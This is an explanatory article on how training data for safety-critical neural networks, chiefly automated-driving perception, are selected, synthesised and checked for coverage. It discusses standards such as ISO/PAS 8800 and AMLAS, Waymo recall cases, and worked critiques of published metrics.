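# Selecting and synthesising training data for neural networks in safety-critical systems

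## Why does the choice of training data matter for safety?

A neural network is a program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. Its designers choose the general form of a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and a training procedure then sets the weights using a collection of data. Engineers use neural networks to find pedestrians in camera images, recognise a runway from an approaching aircraft and mark suspicious areas on medical scans. They call these systems safety-critical because a wrong output can injure or kill someone.

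Developers shape training data by selecting and synthesising it. Selecting means deciding which available samples to record, label, keep, repeat or discard. Synthesising means using a simulator or a generative model (a network that produces images or other data) to create synthetic data, which consists of inputs and labels that nobody recorded from the world. Much of the research on both concerns road vehicles, particularly perception, the part of an automated car that turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) into a description of what is nearby.

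### How a network learns from examples

Take a network that has to recognise road signs. Its developers gather, say, 100,000 photographs and pay people to note which sign each one shows; that note is the label. Training starts from weights with more or less random values. For each photograph the network computes a score for every type of sign, and a formula called the loss function turns the scores and the label into a single number, which is high when the correct sign has scored low. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction of change that would reduce this number, and the procedure moves the weight a small step that way. After a great many repetitions it has reduced the average over all n examples:

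average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x is a photograph, y its label, f the network and ℓ the loss on one photograph.

This procedure never defines a stop sign. It favours weights that give right answers on the training photographs, and very many settings of the weights do so. One setting might respond to the eight-sided outline and another to a red patch with a junction behind it. The two agree on photographs that resemble the training set, but they may disagree on a faded stop sign beside a straight road. If the training data contain no such picture, they do not determine which of the two settings the developers get. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2023) make the same point in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, noting that two networks can do equally well by their loss functions and have completely different weaknesses, none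 of them obvious.

As a rule of thumb, a neural network is dependable only on inputs close to what its training examples represent. Even this slightly overstates its dependability, because a change that looks trivial to a person can be a large one for the network. In one experiment that Abrecht and colleagues cite, researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey, and the network then detected a person. Not every unfamiliar input produces an error, but errors become more likely as inputs move away from the training data, and it is hard to predict where they will occur.

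A reviewer can look for a fault in conventional software by reading the code. If a line makes a car brake when an object is within a given distance, the reviewer can question that distance and trace what happens next. Safety standards for ordinary software build on practices like this. In *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, Adler, Akram and other Bosch engineers (2019) reviewed 43 publications and observed that code inspection and restrictions on the programming language do not carry over easily to a trained network. Such a network contains perhaps millions of numbers, with no line about stop signs or braking. The engineers think reviewers are left mostly with statistical testing of a black box, and those tests depend on data too.

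Developers can sometimes take a neural network off the safety-critical path by supervising it with a second channel built by traditional engineering, as Adler and colleagues describe. This supervisor is hard to design without losing the performance for which the developers wanted a network. Where they cannot build one, they have to rely heavily on the network's data to show that the network is safe.

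### Operating conditions and datasets

Somebody has to define the conditions of use before anyone can judge whether the training examples are close enough to them. These conditions are usually called the operational design domain, or ODD. The engineering body SAE International defines it as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system is specifically designed, including limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A car developed for motorways is outside its domain on a mountain road. A company can also narrow the domain after deployment. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, added restrictions for bad weather on 20 April 2026, the same day one of its empty cars failed to stop at a flooded stretch of road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety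 issue* (2026).

A description of this sort is coarse. It can include rain at night on a two-lane road, but not every pattern of reflections that a wet road produces in a camera image. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that the ODD can guide the data collection strategy but cannot specify the data's contents in detail, so recordings from varied places and conditions have to capture the unlisted details by chance.

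Developers divide their data into three sets. They use training data to fit the network and validation data to choose between versions of it, such as a larger and a smaller one. They use test data, which some safety documents call verification data, to judge the final version. They should keep the test data aside until then, because a team that tries twenty versions on the same pictures and keeps the best has partly fitted its choice to those pictures.

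"Validation" has a second meaning in safety engineering, where it means establishing that the whole system is safe enough in use. Machine-learning and safety engineers can easily confuse the two meanings when they talk to each other. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a UN proposal on automated driving that counts virtual, track and real-world testing as validation. A good score on a network's validation set therefore doesn't establish that the car is safe enough to use.

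The results of the safety work go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the UN draft would require manufacturers to submit one. If part of the evidence is a test score, the strength of the argument depends on how closely the test data match conditions on the road.

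The inputs a network receives in service can stop matching the data used to train it, which is called distribution shift. This can happen as seasons change, sensors age, and new styles of clothing and vehicles appear. Developers can also cause it by fitting a new camera or adding synthetic images that differ from real ones. Augmentation, which alters a recorded sample to make another, can have the same effect. For instance, if developers add fog to a photograph taken on a clear day, the network may not process the added fog as it would real fog.

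### From a gap in the data to a hazard

ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. Abrecht and colleagues use its terms to trace how a gap in training data can lead to a failure on the road. In one of their examples, the training data doesn't include a sign that requires drivers to stop. This leaves a weakness in the network, which the standard calls a functional insufficiency. The weakness does no harm until the car approaches such a sign, perhaps years later. That encounter is the triggering condition. The network then gives a wrong output, for example by classifying the sign as an advertisement or failing to detect it. As a result, the software that plans the car's movements does not stop the car, and it drives into the junction.

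A wrong output does not always make the car behave incorrectly. If the network mistakes the new sign for another one that also requires stopping, the car still stops. A second sensor may also make up for the error. The same wrong output can also have a different cause, such as an attacker's sticker that makes the network miss an ordinary stop sign. That failure needs a different remedy, so a developer who knows only that the network missed a sign does not know what to change.

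Published accounts of real failures tend to describe what went wrong without tracing it back to the training data. On six occasions in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered construction zones. In May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the ramp signs. It said the Bay Area cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The public filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), leaves the description of the cause blank. A shortage of construction zones in the training data could explain these failures, but so could other causes.

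Some failures plainly have causes other than training data. In the flooding defect, a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo has had a longer series of problems with school buses. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped for a bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a change in how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, after which it sometimes computed that the car was obstructing the bus. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a car stopped and sent a query to a remote human assistant, asking whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the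 bus, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It is not obvious that more pictures of school buses would have fixed the prediction fault, though they might have made the query in Austin unnecessary. The matter is still open. In November 2026 NHTSA began a recall query, an inquiry into an earlier recall, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

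### Why average accuracy misleads

Even a good test often fails to reveal a gap in the data before the car reaches the road, because rare cases have little effect on the overall score. For example, if a network has to detect people in a million test images, only 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, might show wheelchair users after dark.

| Images | Number | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users after dark | 1,000 | 800 | 20% |
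| Everything else | 999,000 | 200 | 99.98% |
| All images | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The network is 99.9% accurate and misses four in five of the wheelchair users. In general, if a condition makes up a share p of the inputs,

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy elsewhere + p × accuracy in the condition.

If the rare condition appears in one of every 1,000 test images (p = 0.001), a network that fails every time it appears has an overall failure rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than one that never fails on it. A test set of 10,000 images would contain about ten examples of the condition, too few to measure its failure rate precisely, and a much smaller set could easily contain none.

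The same averaging happens in training, where a standard loss function gives every example equal weight. Safety engineers instead measure risk as the frequency of an event multiplied by its severity. Abrecht and colleagues note that a common loss function does not reflect that mistaking a person for road surface is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Developers can give dangerous cases more weight in the loss function or repeat them in the data, so the number of wheelchair users they include also affects how much errors on them count in training.

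Automatic emergency braking is a real example of how an average can mislead. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, found that systems which brake for pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 27%. On dark roads the effect is negligible, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025). The institute then drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing a test track, varying the dummy's clothing and testing under three levels of light. Two of the three cars hit the dummy in most runs, according to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), IIHS warned that high-visibility clothing may hide pedestrians from the sensors.

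In tests by the motoring organisation AAA, vehicles' night-time avoidance of pedestrians rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, while high-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases and led to a complete loss of detection in others, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. These results don't identify training data as the cause, but they show that a single figure for "pedestrians" can conceal large differences in performance.

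### Why developers cannot simply record more

A hundred conditions that each make up 0.1% of driving would together make up a tenth of all inputs if they did not overlap, so losses that may seem tolerable individually can add up. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many situations that are each rare but together account for much of the risk.

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car predicted the pickup's motion wrongly and hit it. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and the company called the configuration "exceptionally rare" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). The filing gives no cause, but the second collision shows that a rare situation can still lead to more than one crash. Cars that run the same software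 share its weaknesses and tend to make the same mistakes.

Recording more driving is a slow way to collect examples of rare situations. If a situation occurs once in a million kilometres, a developer who wants 1,000 examples of it needs a billion kilometres of driving on average. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 200 kilometres a day, would take nearly 14 years, by which time the roads, the vehicles and probably the cameras would have changed. Almost all of the recordings would show ordinary driving, of which the developer already had plenty.

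Many of the most useful recordings are too dangerous to make. Nobody may send a child into the road in front of a car to collect camera data. A dummy on a track can replace the child, but a track lacks much of the incidental variety of a street. Even harmless scenes can require special arrangements. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reported that Waymo met the Austin school district in December 2025 to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions" around the district's buses.

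Then somebody has to label the recordings. For some tasks that means assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as road, person or vehicle, which is slow and expensive, and people make mistakes. If the same labelling error occurs in both the training and test data, the network learns the error and the test counts it as correct. Privacy also limits what data can be used, because street recordings contain faces and number plates, and medical scans belong to patients who may not have agreed to this use.

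Developers therefore try to spend their labelling budget on the recordings that matter most, and to synthesise what they cannot record safely or often enough. They hope to reduce the risk that a network meets a dangerous condition its data did not prepare it for, and the risk that they fail to discover this gap beforehand. However, selection can distort how often things appear in the data or miss the cases it should find, and synthetic scenes can differ from real ones in ways that no person would notice. Either method can let in wrong labels or deliberate tampering, and either can produce test results that overstate how well the system performs.

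## How is a safety requirement turned into requirements on the data?

A safety analysis of a car identifies hazards, such as driving through a junction without stopping, but the people who assemble a dataset need to know which pictures to collect and how many. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), requires vehicle developers to trace the hazards to requirements on the data. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution, works through an example for a network that detects stop signs, from a target for the whole vehicle down to requirements on individual images.

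### From missed signs to a test score

Engineers first set the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles, for which Hawkins gives no value. They then divide it by the number of stop signs the car will meet over that distance to get the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. For example, if they tolerated one miss in 100,000 miles and the car met 5,000 signs over that distance, the tolerable probability would be 1 in 5,000.

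The detector has many chances to find each sign, because the camera delivers a stream of still images, called frames. In each frame it draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around any sign and classifies it. Other software combines the results and decides whether to stop. Engineers work out how many successful frames this software needs, and use the car's maximum speed and worst-case braking to work out how far away it must recognise the sign. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

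- The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must not report one in more than 1% of frames (the likeliest reading of an ambiguous sentence).
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A detector with a 95% detection rate can miss very few signs, but only if its misses are scattered. If they were independent, it would miss five frames in a row about once in three million attempts. But successive frames of one sign look much alike. A detector that always found 19 signs out of 20 and never found the twentieth, perhaps because it was faded, would also succeed in 95% of frames, and the car would miss one sign in 20. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a pedestrian-braking system, existing only in a simulator, that has a separate limit on runs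 of misses. In 99% of sequences of five frames, its detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame.

Hawkins then converts all three requirements into a single score, mean average precision (mAP). It begins with the overlap between the detector's box and the true one:

intersection over union = area shared by both boxes / area covered by either box

Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. Once developers have decided how much overlap makes a detection correct, they can calculate two fractions:

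precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all signs present

The network gives each detection a confidence score, and developers choose a threshold below which they ignore detections. With a lower threshold, the network detects more signs but usually reports more false ones too. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the mean precision over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for each type of object. For stop signs, Hawkins requires an mAP of at least 0.90.

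The detector must reach this score across a list of conditions. There are four levels each of rain and fog, four settings for glare and three for ambient light. The sign may be unobstructed, 10% hidden or 50% hidden, with no damage, minor damage or severe damage. These make 1,728 combinations, including some that are impossible.

### From the score to the images

The data requirements follow from the score and the list of conditions. Hawkins groups them under four properties: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. He checks them on about 52,000 images of 43 classes of traffic sign, recorded on German roads for a car that will drive in the UK. The developers set aside 20% of each class for internal testing.

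| Property | Requirement | What the developers found or did |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent what the car's own camera will record | The recording camera was a different one, with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| Relevance | Every sign is one found on UK roads | They removed images of signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Accuracy | Each box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | They trained the labellers and checked random samples |
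| Balance | Each sign in the UK regulations has an equal number of images | They merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the many speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | Images represent each viable combination of the listed conditions | They found too little heavy rain and added synthetic samples |

The developers used generative AI to make the additional images with rain and glare, and simple mathematical models to make those with fog. They then inspected a random sample of the AI-generated images to confirm that they were relevant and accurate.

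### Where the example is weak

The German source is the most obvious problem. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), which proposed the four properties, uses almost the same case, a set of only German road signs for a system on UK roads, as an example of irrelevant data. The stop sign itself probably transfers well, since both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP. But removing German signs does not add any that exist only in Britain, so it cannot produce equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations. British cars also drive on the left and pass different road markings, buildings and advertisements, any of which could affect what the network detects.

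*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives stricter advice on this point. It recommends that developers record why data from elsewhere still apply, and check that the images show the road furniture of the countries where the system will operate. The use case gives a reason for accepting the different camera, but the only measure it offers for the different country is removing signs. A separate test on British roads would be much better evidence.

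Using a single score is a more serious weakness, because a detector can reach the required score and still fail the safety requirements. A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false detections, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90. So does a detector that finds every sign with a precision of 90% at every level of recall. The first detector misses a sign in 10% of frames, twice what the safety requirement allows.

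Box overlap is also a poor substitute for distance. Suppose a sign 80 metres away fills 20 by 20 pixels, and the detector draws a box of 21 by 21 pixels around it. The overlap is 0.91, which is very good, but a car that judged distance from the size of the box alone would place the sign almost 4 metres too close, when the limit is 1.2 metres.

Hawkins accepts that the threshold of 0.90 needs justifying, and proposes to show that an overlap poor enough to fail the mAP requirement also breaks the distance requirement. As worded, this would show only that the mAP requirement is not unnecessarily strict. The safety argument needs the converse, that any detector which breaks the distance requirement also fails the mAP requirement.

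Separate limits avoid much of this trouble. The SMIRK developers cap the miss rate at 7% within 50 metres, false positives at 0.1% per image and position error at 50 centimetres. A matrix links each limit to the data requirements that support it. The position limit, for instance, depends on correct labels and tightly drawn boxes. Developers can still use mAP to choose between networks, provided they then test each safety requirement individually.

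Balancing the classes gives the network enough examples of rare signs to learn from, but it also misrepresents how common each sign is. Suppose one sign is 99 times as common as another on the road, and a blurred picture looks equally like either. A network trained on equal numbers of both would give each a probability of about 50%, although the common sign is the right answer 99 times in 100. Developers may accept extra false alarms for a rare sign that is dangerous to miss, but they should do so deliberately and measure the result.

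Hawkins wants an independent team to fill the verification data, which are used for the final test, with extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog with partly hidden signs in low light, rather than balance them. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the score does not estimate how often the car would miss a sign in ordinary driving. To estimate misses per 1,000 miles, developers would have to measure the miss rate in each condition and weight it by how often the car will meet that condition. The use case does not include this calculation.

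The synthetic weather adds some uncertainty, since rain that looks plausible to a person may not affect the network as real rain does. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* describes showing that synthetic data suit the real operating domain as an open challenge. The final fog test also uses altered images, with artificial haze in place of fog. The chosen network keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins wants to show that it is no worse in fog than a competent human driver, but he does not convert 0.5 into metres of visibility or report how drivers perform at that level. He mentions that developers may respond to such results by limiting how much fog the car may drive in.

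### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

None of these numbers comes from ISO/PAS 8800. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too widely and change too quickly for detailed process or product requirements, so the specification sets out principles for building a safety argument for each project. For data, it requires developers to define a lifecycle, look for insufficiencies that could affect safety, specify countermeasures and keep each dataset requirement traceable to a safety requirement. The older road-vehicle standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, still apply. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how their requirements apply to the dataset through the safety requirements on the AI system.

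*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, 2025, revised April 2026) describes this lifecycle. Developers first write the dataset requirements. They then design the dataset, which includes choosing between recorded, synthetic and augmented samples, and implement it by collecting, generating and labelling those samples. Verification checks the dataset against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. In the stop-sign example, developers verify the dataset by counting the images of heavy rain, and validate it by checking whether those images are suitable for developing a detector that works in heavy rain. They continue to maintain the dataset after deployment, as roads and sensors change.

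The specification also lists properties from which developers can derive further requirements: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness covers the range of operating conditions, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances to the input. Representativeness concerns how often conditions occur, so it can conflict with the equal class sizes in the stop-sign example.

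Independence means that information does not leak between the training and test data. Abbaspour and colleagues name two common violations: putting successive frames of one video into different sets, and taking all the data from the same streets in the same weather. Hawkins has no data requirement for independence. His developers set aside 20% of the images in each class, but pictures of the same physical sign could still end up on both sides of the split. They could avoid this by keeping all images of a given sign, or better still of a given area, in one set.

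### Finding the cause of an insufficiency

ISO/PAS 8800 recommends a safety analysis of the dataset's requirements, design and implementation. Abbaspour and colleagues compare four methods that safety engineers also use for other kinds of system.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the plan. For the stop-sign detector, these might turn up no images at night, less heavy rain than required or wrong boxes around half-hidden signs. HAZOP is good for finding problems early, but it takes a lot of work and depends on the participants' judgement. Fault tree analysis starts with a known failure, such as a missed stop sign, and works backwards through its possible causes. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with a possible failure in a particular labelling step and works forwards to its effects. It is detailed but can overlook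 failures caused by a combination of steps. System-theoretic process analysis is used to find unsafe interactions, for instance between a change in the data and the training process, and tends to generate more scenarios than a team can easily rank.

In their worked example, Abbaspour and colleagues require a dataset to have at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated. A test dataset fails because only 9,500 of its 11,000 images have annotations, though it would pass a check that only counted images. The engineers trace the failure to 1,500 frames that never went through annotation. Collecting more images would not fix this, since the new ones might miss annotation too.

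Another requirement allows at most 70% of an annotated pedestrian to be hidden. The engineers test values just below, at and just above this limit, and they also reject a sample marked as 70% if the measurement was wrong. These checks can establish that the dataset follows the rule, but the safety analysis must justify the 70% limit separately, because a pedestrian who is 80% hidden behind a parked car is still at risk.

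The engineers also use their experience to guess at errors, such as a network mistaking shadows for obstacles. They propose to generate scenes with dangerous shadows and add them to the test data, and claim that this gives objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements. This claim is too strong, because the network may fail the test, and passing it is weak evidence if the shadows are unrealistic. The paper also switches between mistaking shadows for obstacles and failing to detect pedestrians in high-contrast lighting. These errors need different test scenes, because the first could cause needless braking and the second a collision.

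### Arguing that the data are sufficient

AMLAS, the method by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, follows a similar sequence for data but places more weight on the written argument. Developers define the data requirements and justify them in a report. They then generate three datasets, for development, internal testing and verification, and log their decisions. Next they check the datasets against the requirements, explain any discrepancies, and assemble the results into the data part of the safety case. There they claim only that the data are sufficient to make a safe network possible, since data alone cannot guarantee one.

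The people who gather the verification data try to make the network fail in realistic ways, and they keep the data from its developers. Otherwise the developers could train the network on the particular pictures it got wrong without fixing the general weakness that caused the errors.

AMLAS also covers labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which three specialists labelled images first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements. The same network made 30% fewer errors with the discussed labels. A data requirement should therefore specify how people settle difficult cases, as well as how many labels they produce.

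AMLAS leaves room for judgement, as SMIRK shows. SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS throughout and required images of every type of pedestrian in their operating domain. The simulator offered eight figures, and they ran 616 scenarios with each, 4,928 in total. They assigned three figures to development, two to internal testing and the other three to verification. As a result, the only child and the only construction worker appear only in the verification data. This makes verification a demanding test of whether the detector can recognise unfamiliar people, but the training data lack some of the types that the data as a whole include. A completeness requirement therefore has to state which of the datasets it applies to.

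### Starting from the network's failures

The methods so far mostly work downwards from the safety requirements to the data. At a 2025 conference, researchers from Bosch and the University of Kassel proposed combining this with evidence from a trained network. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, divide the operational design domain into regions, such as rainy evenings with a distant pedestrian, and test each region. The network is acceptable in a region o if

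P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

where s is its performance, τ the minimum required and 1 − α the confidence that developers want. With a required detection rate of 95% and a confidence of 95%, finding 19 signs out of 20 in heavy rain would not be enough. If every detection rate was equally plausible beforehand, that result makes it only about 28% likely that the true rate is 95% or higher. Moustafa and colleagues call this a data gap, because there are too few samples for a reliable estimate. If the detector found only 1,600 signs out of 2,000, there would be little doubt that it was inadequate, which they call a confirmed performance gap. Developers should respond to a data gap with more test samples. For a confirmed gap, they need to find out whether the training data or the design of the network is at fault.

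The total risk is a weighted sum over the regions:

total risk = sum of p(o) × R(o)

Here p(o) is how often the network meets region o, and R(o) is its average loss there. The total is an average weighted by p(o), so a rare region has little effect on it unless the loss there is very large. The formula therefore does not support Moustafa and colleagues' argument that even small errors in rare regions can raise the total significantly. The separate threshold for each region protects rare situations, as does a loss that reflects how severe each failure would be.

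After confirming a gap in the training data, Moustafa and colleagues would generate synthetic samples for that region, mix them with real data, retrain the network and test it again. They would combine this with active learning, in which the current network helps to choose the next samples. Active learning alone favours samples about which the network is uncertain, whether or not errors on them would be dangerous, so the safety requirements would direct it to the regions that matter for safety. Retesting would show whether the new data improve the network, which counting images cannot do. However, the same generator would supply both the training and the test samples, so an improvement might not carry over to real scenes. Moustafa and colleagues present only a concept, with no experiment to measure how much of it would.

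## How can one tell whether a dataset covers the operating conditions?

Developers can test a network on rainy evenings only if they have pictures of rainy evenings, so they need a way to find out which conditions a dataset lacks. How well a dataset matches the operating conditions is usually called its coverage, which combines completeness (whether every relevant condition or combination of conditions is present) with representativeness (whether each occurs about as often as it will in operation).

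A dataset can be complete or representative without being both. Suppose a city has snow on ten days a year. A dataset with equal numbers of snowy and dry pictures is complete for those two conditions but far from representative. Recording on ten randomly chosen days gives a fair sample of the city's weather but has about a 76% chance of including no snow. European aviation guidance calls for both properties, and developers have to measure them separately.

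### Counting combinations

To measure completeness, developers list the factors that matter, divide each one into levels and count the combinations, or cells, for which they have data:

completeness = cells with at least one sample / all viable cells

In Hawkins's stop-sign example, rain, fog and glare have four levels each and the other three factors have three levels each, which gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 conditions. Pairing each condition with each of the 43 sign classes gives 74,304 cells, but there are only about 52,000 images. Even if every image fell in a different cell, about 30% of the cells would be empty. With real recordings, many more would be empty, because so many recordings show undamaged signs in clear daylight.

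Some cells combine conditions that cannot occur together. If glare means direct sunlight, for example, no image can show both glare and darkness. Removing these cells is reasonable, but it raises the coverage score, so developers should record why they removed each one. A cell also counts as filled if it contains a single image, which is too few to estimate a failure rate. Putting 100 images in every cell of the full grid would take 7.4 million images.

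Software testers have a cheaper method, called combinatorial testing, which covers every pair of values instead of every full combination. It relies on the assumption that most failures depend on one or two factors. In the stop-sign example there are three pairs of four-level factors with 16 combinations each, nine mixed pairs with 12 and three pairs of three-level factors with 9:

3 × 16 + 9 × 12 + 3 × 9 = 183 pairs of values

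Each image shows one level of each of the six factors, so it covers 15 of these pairs. Developers need at least 16 images per class, because rain and fog have 16 combinations and an image can show only one of them. For all 43 classes, the minimum is 688 images.

A pairwise plan can miss failures that need three or more factors together. Suppose the detector misses a sign only in heavy rain and dense fog when the sign is also badly damaged. The plan could include heavy rain with dense fog in one picture, heavy rain with damage in another and dense fog with damage in a third, and never combine all three. The six factors have 847 possible triples of values, and 16 conditions can cover at most 320 of them, or 38%. Covering every triple takes at least 64 conditions per class, or 2,752 images. That is still few for machine learning, but somebody has to find or stage a badly damaged example of each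 sign in heavy rain and dense fog.

Failures of this kind do seem to occur. Bernhard's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving*, tested a pedestrian detector that controlled the brakes of a simulated car. One group of failures combined very dense fog with a pedestrian who stumbled or crouched, moved slower than about one metre per second, and had one of three particular body models out of eleven. The search found these failures by varying earlier cases, so some of the shared features may be accidental.

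A larger group of 80 failures occurred with the sun 0.47° above the horizon, when daylight was poor and the simulated street lights had not come on. Bernhard's pairwise plan changed the sun's height in steps of 10°, so it could find a band this narrow only if one of the tested heights fell inside it. When developers divide a continuous factor into levels, they are guessing where the network's behaviour changes.

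The list of factors can also be incomplete. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) measured pairwise coverage on images for a network that marks railway tracks. The images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. Adding artificial fog to the test images reduced the average overlap between the predicted and true areas from 57.68% to 43.87%. Some of this drop may be due to the artificial fog looking unlike real fog, but the coverage score could not indicate any problem with fog, because it counted only pairs of the chosen labels.

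### Comparing frequencies

Representativeness requires a target distribution, which specifies how much of the data should fall into each interval, or bin, of a factor. Let pᵢ be the target share for bin i, qᵢ the share in the dataset and n the number of samples. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, giving more weight to those in bins that should contain little:

χ² = n × sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

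In the usual test, developers reject the dataset if independent samples from the target would produce a χ² at least as large less than 5% of the time. For a given difference in shares, χ² grows in proportion to the number of samples, n. Suppose half of all aircraft encounters should come from the left, and in the dataset 50.2% do. With 10,000 samples χ² is 0.16, well below the rejection limit of 3.84. With 1.97 million samples the same difference gives a χ² of about 32, and the dataset fails. Any large dataset will differ a little from its target, so it will almost always fail. Developers want to know whether the difference is large enough to matter, which the test doesn't measure.

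Two other measures do not grow with the number of samples in this way. Cramér's V, in the version used here, removes the factor n:

V = √(χ² / n)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the shares by their ratio:

D = sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence and V are both zero when the data match the target exactly. The divergence is highly sensitive to bins that contain far too little data, because the ratio inside the logarithm becomes very large. V is more sensitive to bins that contain far too much.

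In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried all three measures on 1.97 million rows of simulated flight data. The data came from tests of two experimental neural networks that tell an aircraft how to avoid another, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. The chi-squared test rejected even the time to closest approach, which matched its target almost perfectly. This is partly because the dataset is so large, and partly because the test assumes that rows are independent, when successive rows often come from the same encounter.

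There are no official pass marks for the other two measures, so Stefani and colleagues proposed their own, under which a divergence of 0.5 or more fails, as does a V of 0.4 or more. Relative altitude, the height difference between the aircraft, gave contradictory results. The data spanned 93% of the permitted range and filled 90% of the bins, and V was 0.17, which counts as good, but the divergence was 1.04, which is a fail.

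The researchers attribute this mainly to empty bins. The divergence is infinite if a bin that should contain data has none, so they gave every empty bin a floor value of one in a million. An empty bin that should contain 1% of the data then adds 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001), or 0.09, to the divergence. With a floor of one in a billion, it would add 0.16. The same bin adds 0.01 to the square of V, regardless of the floor. A floor of one in a million is about two rows out of 1.97 million, so a bin with one row can score slightly worse than an empty bin.

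Empty bins can therefore inflate the divergence, but they cannot explain a gap this large. If V were 0.17 under the published formula, moving at most 8% of the rows to other bins would make the data match the target exactly, and the divergence could be no higher than about 0.3, even with the floor. The altitude chart shows a much bigger mismatch: most of the data lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target extends 2,800 feet in each direction. Most of the divergence comes from the region between a few hundred and 2,000 feet, where the dataset has far too few rows.

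The likely explanation is an extra division in the calculation of V. In their discussion, Stefani and colleagues describe dividing by the degrees of freedom (here the number of bins minus one, or 99) as well as by the number of rows, but their formula doesn't divide by the degrees of freedom. Removing that division multiplies V by √99, or about 10.

| Factor | Bins filled | Divergence | V as published | V without the extra division |
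|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 90% | 1.04 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Own vertical speed | 64% | 1.55 | 0.24 | 2.3 |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | 99% | 1.12 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Relative heading | 95% | 1.16 | 0.56 | 5.5 |
| Distance to the other aircraft | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.013 |

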